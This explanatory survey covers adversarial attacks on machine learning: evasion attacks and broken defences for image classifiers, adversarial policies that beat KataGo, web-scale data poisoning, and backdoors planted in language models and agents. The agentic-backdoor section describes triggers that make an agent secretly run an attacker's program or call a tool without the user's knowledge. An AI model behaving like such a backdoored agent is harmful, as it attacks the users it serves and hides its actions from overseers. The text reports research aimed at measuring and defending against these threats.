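Experiments on image classifiers commonly let the attacker change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each of its 32 by 32 pixels.

An experimenter with full access to the model can use projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues did for training. The search starts at a random point inside these ranges. At each step, the experimenter recalculates the gradient and moves every colour value, for example by two levels, in the direction that increases the loss. If a value's range ends at 108, a two-level increase from 107 stops at 108. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran this search and similar ones for 100 to 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients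 Give a False Sense of Security*.

Experimenters also have to decide whether any wrong label counts as success or the attack must produce one particular label, which is harder. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues required a particular label, chosen at random, because otherwise a German shepherd labelled as a Dobermann would count as a successful attack.

An experimenter without access to a model's internals can learn from its answers. If the model returns scores, the experimenter changes part of the image and keeps the change if the correct label's score drops. Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by testing the colour values one at a time would take 3,072 queries, so practical methods change many values at once. If the model returns only a label, the experimenter can start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, undoing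 any step that restores the correct label, until the picture looks like the original.

In a transfer attack, the experimenter crafts an image on a substitute model and needs no output from the target until testing the finished image. The attack works only if the two models share a weakness, so a model that resists transferred images may still fail when someone attacks it directly.

### Twenty-two defences and two that held

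Gradient methods need a slope to follow. If a defence removes the slope or makes it point in useless directions, the search stalls even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. Athalye and colleagues call this effect "obfuscated gradients". They looked for it in all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set for an attacker.

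One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of on/off switches. With ten switches, a value of 0.66 turns on the first six. A small change to the colour either flips a switch or does nothing, so a switch has no slope. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended model as designed, but replaced the switches with smooth ramps when they calculated the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to find adversarial examples.

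Another defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border, so that a gradient calculated for one version was wrong for the next. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack a wide range of random versions. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of versions at each step, and the attack worked on every image, even when it had to succeed ten times out of ten.

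| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under attack reported by its designers | Accuracy measured by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Turns colour values into switches | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Shows the model a different version each time | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
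| PixelDefend | Repairs the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked images | 46% | 47% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so figures can be compared only within a row. Adding thermometer encoding made the defense weaker, since adversarial training without it reached 47%. The model with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

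The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, uses a generative model to redraw handwritten digits before classifying them. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The claims held for two defences. One was adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues. The other was a closely related method that claimed only 16% accuracy when changes to the image were limited to half the size.

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

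The designers of the defences had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Against detectors that flag suspicious images, for example, they could take a genuine picture of another class and alter the input until the model's internal representations of the two were nearly the same. But no single method worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

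One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can then change which outputs are kept, making the model's predictions change abruptly. Its designers intended this to destroy the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes handled such cases by switching to query methods, which don't use a gradient, even when one was available to the attacker.

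The two studies tested 22 defences, and two of them kept their original claims. This result can't be generalised to all defences, because Athalye and colleagues left out defences with certificates, and Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each distinct idea. But they did not pick defences for being weak, and they reported every one they selected. All 22 had passed peer review, so a published accuracy under attack was poor evidence of robustness unless someone other than the designers had tried to break the defence.

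### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

Robust accuracy measured in an experiment is an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attack, because the experiment reveals only the failures caused by the attacks it includes. Adding another attack can lower this figure but not raise it. For example, if two attacks each make the model misclassify 30 of 100 images, and ten of those images are the same, robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 50% against an attacker who can try both.

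RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, tests each model with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Three of them use gradients and one uses only queries. AutoAttack was a large improvement on the tests designers had been reporting. In late 2020, the leaderboard included four published defences that classified between 89% and 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but fewer than 2% under AutoAttack. The k-winners-take-all model classified 18.5% correctly under attack. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues classified 44% correctly, close to what its designers had claimed two years earlier.

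Because designers know AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks in advance, they can adjust a defence until those attacks fail, either deliberately or simply by keeping whatever raises the score. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, argues that adaptive tests take too long and cannot be standardised, and that a fixed set gives accurate estimates if the leaderboard restricts which designs it accepts. It still invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that a score may be too high.

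A model can also defeat standard attacks by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on paper ballots. Some were so confident that they output exactly one for one answer and zero for the other. Limited numerical precision then reduced the gradient to zero, so the attack could not use it to work out how to change the image. The models looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

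Adversarial training can also produce models that seem more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, sometimes produces models whose loss surface is so jagged that a ten-step gradient attack gets stuck. Accuracy under that attack barely changed during training, while other measurements showed a sharp loss of robustness.

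Athalye and colleagues published a list of five warning signs for this problem. They include a one-step attack beating a many-step one, a query attack beating an attack that uses the gradient, and an attack failing on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them. Thermometer encoding had shown one sign from the start, because adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the whole checklist and still appear robust because of a broken gradient.

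A fixed set of test attacks can be weaker than newer attacks even when no defence has been tuned to it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels, such as 20 in a CIFAR-10 image, but may change each by any amount. It compares a new attack with an established combination of several. The new attack was never more than 1.2 points weaker than the combination, and it was significantly stronger against two models. An operator who relied on the older combination would have overestimated how robust those two models were.

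### The leading models in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each of the leaderboard's four tracks. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the attack success rate among images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Images and limit | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
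|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. A limit of 0.5 on the total length of a change allows each value in a CIFAR-10 image to shift by about 2.3 levels if the change is spread evenly. For comparison, an undefended model on the 2020 leaderboard classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and none under AutoAttack, so the attack success rate was 100%.

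Defended models are therefore much harder to fool, but they make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, the most robust model misclassifies about 21 of every 100 unaltered photographs, while the best undefended model misclassifies nine. Part of that difference comes from the models' different architectures. Where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the track. His wider comparison shows drops of up to 17.5 points, but it uses substitutes for missing architectures, and the accuracy listed for the leading CIFAR-100 model's substitute appears to be a CIFAR-10 figure.

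For an operator whose system rarely meets an attacker, that loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit. If a motor insurer's image model loses eight percentage points of accuracy across all claims to resist computed pixel changes that appear in one claim in a thousand, it will make more mistakes overall.

All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique that designers add to a network after adversarial training. For each feature inside the network, it blocks small variations around the average value and lets larger ones through. Variations within the blocked range don't affect the output, so an attacker has no gradient to follow there. An adaptive attacker would look at that component first. AutoAttack was not designed to target it, so the 75.3% is best read as an upper limit.

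*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, probably from an earlier state of the leaderboard. That model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% without an attack. The best score under attack had been 65.9% in late 2020 and 71.1% in 2023, so most of the progress came early and the latest gains were small. The newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

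To test whether more computing power would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different size and quality, fitted a formula to the results, and extrapolated. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. An extrapolation this long is reliable only if the formula still holds at that scale, and a better training method would change the result. Still, it suggests that scaling up the methods of 2024 will not be enough to solve the problem.

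Three members of the research team then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misclassified. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some attacked images no longer showed the original object, and a few clearly showed something else. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid for such reasons. Excluding those images raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small and the participants knew its purpose, but the published examples show that a change of eight levels is not always harmless in so small an image.

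The same study gave the 2,629 images to GPT-4, a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. It labelled 44% of them correctly, while the three people averaged about 64%. This was a transfer test, meaning that the attack had targeted a different model, and an attack aimed at GPT-4 itself might have fooled it more often. However, only the people also labelled the unaltered images, so some of GPT-4's errors may be due to the pictures' tiny size rather than the attack. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about its successors.

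### The objection to pixel limits

A claimant who wants money for an undamaged car could submit a photograph of a different car, and has no reason to keep a forgery within eight brightness levels of the original for each colour value. Critics conclude that experiments with small limits on pixel changes do not represent any real attacker. Researchers did choose these limits partly for convenience. RobustBench's maintainers say they started with them because they were the most studied, and plan to add others.

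Supporters of the experiments reply that small changes are the easiest to defend against. An attacker who may alter an uploaded file in any way can still choose to change each value by no more than eight levels, so a defence that fails against small changes also fails when larger ones are allowed. Bartoldson and colleagues add that if nobody can protect a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories, protecting much larger general-purpose models may be impractical or even impossible.

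The reply is sound for an attacker who knows the model and submits files directly. It is weaker for one who must print a pattern and hold it in front of a camera, because the camera will not reproduce exact pixel values. It also applies only if the attacker can compute the change, and people who attack real systems often use cruder methods.

A system that resists small changes in a test may not resist larger ones. Athalye and colleagues note that training a system to resist changes up to a maximum per value gives only limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured another way, such as by their total length.

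### Opponents that make a program play badly

In experiments on game-playing programs, the rules of the game define what the attacker may do, which avoids the dispute about realistic limits on attackers. The target is a policy, a trained model that chooses an action in each situation. The attacker trains an "adversarial policy", an opponent that learns to exploit that particular target using only legal moves.

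Gleave and colleagues introduced this threat model in 2020 with simulated robots that compete in a shared environment. The attacker controlled one robot and could influence the opponent only by moving that robot. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an adversary in such environments can often win by causing only small changes in the opponent's actions. The attacked programs were also worse than humans at their tasks, which left open whether a much stronger player would have the same weakness.

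Wang and colleagues therefore chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations. Its strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

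The attackers could run their own copy of KataGo and see how its network evaluated any position, but they could not read its parameters. This is a grey-box attack, and anyone can mount it against a program that is free to download. The adversary began as a random network and trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network, not its own, to predict KataGo's moves. A random network would almost never beat KataGo, so training started against early, weak versions. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it faced a later version or one that searched more.

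The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by allowing KataGo to pass only when passing could not change the result, then repeated the adversary's training.

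The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until the whole group is lost. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. More search reduced its success rate, but it still won 72% of games against the unpatched program at ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This was far more than the first attack needed and could amount to around 2,000 days on a single data-centre processor.

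Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. They trained only in games against KataGo, and their moves work only against an opponent with KataGo's blind spot. An ordinary player who sees that a group is in danger will save it and win. Wang and colleagues regard these losses as the sign of a real attack, because an adversary that simply played better Go would beat the amateurs too.

Wang and colleagues also contrast their method with concurrent work by Lan and colleagues, who caused KataGo to play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. They object that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves has easier ways to win. The weakness that Wang and colleagues exploited is not specific to KataGo's code. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to beat a private copy of AlphaZero, another Go program, in 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

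Human experts learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without computer help. The adversary also beat other Go programs it had never trained against. Finding the weakness took substantial computing power and a copy of the target program, but once it was published, a good player could exploit it without either.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training, a form of adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training an earlier adversary further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and from another in which KataGo gives away two stones. The researchers trained the earlier adversary again, and the new one won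 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. It again used a ring, but a larger and more oblong one than the original.

These win rates are lower than those against the original program, and the researchers suggest that the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the training did not remove the weakness. The developer had taught KataGo to recognise the rings in its training positions, and each new adversary could look for a ring that differed enough from those. The adversary also had the advantage of training against a fixed version of KataGo, which could not adapt in response.

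## Experiments with poisoned training data

The attacks on image classifiers and KataGo left the target's parameters unchanged. In a poisoning experiment, the researcher adds bad examples to the training data, trains a model on the mixture and measures how the model behaves. An attacker may want the model to perform worse in general, to make one chosen error, or to carry a backdoor.

General damage shows up in an ordinary test, because the model does worse on clean data. The common words that lowered a spam filter's precision in 2004 did this kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures it in language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to the poisoned share raised to a power a, so doubling the share multiplied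 the increase by about 2^a. The exponent drifted during training and was higher for larger models, so the damage to a small model doesn't reliably predict the damage to a large one.

An attacker can poison training data to cause a single error, such as classifying the photograph of a particular dent as severe damage, without changing the model's other answers. However, the attacker must choose that photograph before training starts. With a backdoor, the attacker only has to choose a trigger in advance and can later add it to any input.

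### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a network that finds and reads US traffic signs. They copied photographs of stop signs from the training set, pasted an image the size of a sticky note on each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the mixture. They did this with three different images.

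| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, signs without a sticker | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on speed-limit signs without a sticker | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed-limit signs | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer would normally test such a network on photographs set aside for that purpose. None of them shows the sticker, so the test measures only the network's normal behaviour, however many similar photographs are added. The network with the flower backdoor even had a slightly higher average accuracy than the one without a backdoor.

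All three networks had become worse at reading speed-limit signs (second row), so a closer look might have raised suspicion. But a buyer would need a network without a backdoor for comparison, and a buyer who already had one would not need another. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, the backdoors raised the error rate on clean digits by only 0.17 percentage points at most.

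Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. When they compared the network's internal activity on signs with and without the sticker, they found three groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot make this comparison.

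The attacker in these experiments is a supplier who trains the network and can alter its data, labels and settings at will. In the digit test, Gu and colleagues report success with as little as 10% of the training images poisoned. An outsider who can only put material on the web can poison a far smaller share of the training data.

### Getting into the dataset

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers insert the poisoned examples into the dataset themselves, so the success rates they report apply only to attackers who have already managed to do the same. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites dozens of papers that assume an attacker can do this, and examines how an outsider could.

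The first of the two routes examined is to buy expired domains. Maintainers distribute image collections as lists of web addresses, and someone who buys an expired domain on a list can change the pictures but not the captions. In each of ten popular collections, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year or less. On the day one of them, COYO-700M, was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were for sale for under $1,000, because some had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers took to compile it.

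The attack works only if people still download pictures from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection, logged the requests for pictures and answered them with an error message. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who controls images but not their captions can do harm. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million, and trained a model on it. They chose images whose captions already suited the attack and whose domains were for sale for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong class in 60% of cases. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, succeeded in more than 90% of cases. The 1,000 images were 0.00025% of the collection,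 one-fortieth of the share that an attacker could buy for $60.

The second route exploits the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which preserve any malicious edit that has not been reversed when the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. By comparing these predictions with how long editors take to reverse changes, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They did not edit any articles, and they concede that edit limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

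After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check the hashes and discard any image that does not match. This check stops the first attack but also discards many harmless images. One collection from 2018 contained 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The rest had changed, often because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still came without hashes.

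The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot so that trusted editors can remove vandalism. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that anyone had already used the first route. They searched two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no malicious cases.

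### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments on language models set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so if an attack needed a fixed percentage, larger models would take more poisoned text to attack and would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each.

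The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues trained each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered the poisoned documents at random through this text. Each began like a normal document, continued with a made-up keyword and ended in gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the keyword appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without training the model further for a particular task.

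To measure the attack's effect, researchers gave each model 300 unseen passages, with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed on models of every size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded on all of them with 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the size of each training set gives the poisoned share. The last column shows the approximate results in Anthropic's account of the study.

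| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Increase in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The share of poisoned data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. The smallest model was the least affected. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes largely overlapped.

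Two effects might have cancelled out here, since larger models learn from fewer examples while more clean text might dilute the poison. To separate them, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With model size fixed, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They found the same pattern when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German at the trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This model mostly ignored triggers that looked similar to the real one.

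The study leaves open whether the number stays constant for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules than to make them produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

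Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the dataset, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer to hold more poisoned text. But one long page might not work as well as many short ones. In the language-switching experiment, the attack took more poisoned examples to work when each training batch contained many of them, perhaps because it depends on the model adjusting its parameters to the poison many separate times.

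### False medical knowledge

Plausible falsehoods are more dangerous than gibberish, which users notice at once. In a study published by *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by adding machine-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. In the previous experiment, the 250 documents made up about a sixth of that share of the largest model's training data.

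The planted claims need no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may receive a harmful answer. The attack resembles one that causes a chosen error, but it affects a whole topic. The usual medical benchmarks (sets of test questions) did not reveal which models were poisoned. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful answers at a modest 4.8%.

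Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of the model itself. Their program, which works with any model, compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between terms such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues cite an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. A hospital could probably accept that if a doctor reviewed the flagged answers, but a chatbot that answers patients directly would withhold a good deal of sound advice.

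### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a customer's own training by retraining the final layers of a backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, using only clean photographs. The retrained network correctly identified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network derived from one without a backdoor. The backdoor had therefore survived, but in a much weaker form. An attacker who amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker before handing over the network could reduce accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, though this also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

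Evidence up to 2025 was mixed on whether backdoors in language models survive further training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison was mixed in. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. In one earlier study, a gibberish backdoor survived training on good answers and on human preferences, but the larger models had seen less text than usual. In another, backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but the researchers did not plant them during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from web text.

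Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using three further stages of training on clean data: imitating good answers, learning safety preferences, and practising command-line tasks with automatic scoring. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server on the user's machine, which is far more harmful than producing gibberish.

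The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
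|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Safety training barely changed the attack's success rate. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% before safety training, 91.3% after it and 92.7% at the end. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so these tests can miss poisoning in agents, as Gu and colleagues found with accuracy tests.

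Hu and colleagues counted 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. The success rate per try behind the 92.7% figure could be anywhere from about 8%, if all prompts are equally vulnerable, to 92.7%, if some prompts always work and the others never do.

Hu and colleagues also used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens and nearly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. When they reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command on some prompts. A complex and harmful behaviour can therefore survive clean training, but the study does not show that 250 documents would reliably produce it.

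### Fine-tuning and the size of the dose

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gives an attacker a more direct way to poison a model. The datasets may come from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that nobody has closely studied how easily an attacker could infiltrate one. In their fine-tuning experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

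*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the comparison for a backdoor that makes an agent use one of its tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, success depended on the random starting conditions of the run. The model learned from the clean data when not to act, so an attacker who adds too much poison gets a model that misbehaves openly, even without the trigger. Of the 36 successful backdoors in datasets with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

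Other attacks need much less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model to a task. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on average over three runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 25% of the time in a single run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model also did slightly better on the clean task.

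A larger clean dataset gives little protection, but the number of examples an attacker needs ranges from a handful to about a thousand, depending on the behaviour, the model and the stage of training. The figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor. The studies that compared model sizes all found that larger models are at least as easy to poison as smaller ones, although none of the models trained from scratch had more than 13 billion parameters.

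### Finding or removing the poison

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. How much this helps the defender depends on what the poisoned examples look like. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitate a conversation between a user and a backdoored agent with documents that describe the planted rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation. The prose documents lack the conversation format that a filter could search for, and in most settings they also produced the stronger backdoor.

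*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training texts into harmless versions before a model learns from them. It argues for acting this early because nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a backdoor from a deployed model. Rewriting seems well suited to removing odd strings and gibberish, but a false rule stated in clear prose may be harder to remove, since a faithful rewrite would preserve it.

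Levine and Feizi's voting method does not rely on detecting the poisoned examples, but in tests on small photographs its certified guarantees typically held against only a handful of them.

Kaneko's proof that a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's rule assumes a supply of known triggers, and a further experiment tested whether the defender can get them by searching the finished model. The backdoors fired only when all of several chosen strings appeared in the text. The defender used an existing search method to find strings that made the malicious response more likely, built probable triggers from them, and learned the rule from those triggers. This worked for rules with a moderate number of strings. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the required accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender also has to know which response to look for, so the method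 is more useful to an operator who has already seen the agent misbehave than to one checking a new model.

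## Experiments on physical sensors, vehicles and drones

An attacker who uploads an image controls every pixel in it, but one who wants to deceive a passing car has to use something physical, such as a sticker, a beam of light or a radio signal, which the car's sensors record from changing distances and angles. Several more stages of software process the recording before the car brakes or steers, so one model's error may not affect how the car drives.

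### From the sensor to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, its camera takes many images a second. A detector finds the sign in each image and classifies it, and a tracker links these detections so that the system treats them as one sign in one place. A fusion stage combines the result with data from other sensors, such as satellite navigation and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A planner then decides that the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

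A later stage can correct or amplify an earlier error. If the detector misreads a stop sign in one image out of ten and the tracker goes by the majority, the car still stops. But if the planner brakes for any sign that the detector reports even once, a single false detection can stop the car on an open road.

*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes each attack as a chain of such steps with conditions. In one chain, false laser signals hide an object from the lidar and the car hits it. This happens only if the fusion stage favors the lidar over the other sensors, the attack is nearly continuous and the object is close to the car.

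Experiments differ in how far along this path they measure. Some count wrong labels, others count wrong position estimates or commands, and a few count wrong movements of a real vehicle.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the usual gradient search to find patterns that an attacker can print and a camera can detect from a distance. They confined each pattern to the surface of a road sign, penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs taken from different distances and angles. They shaped some patterns like graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

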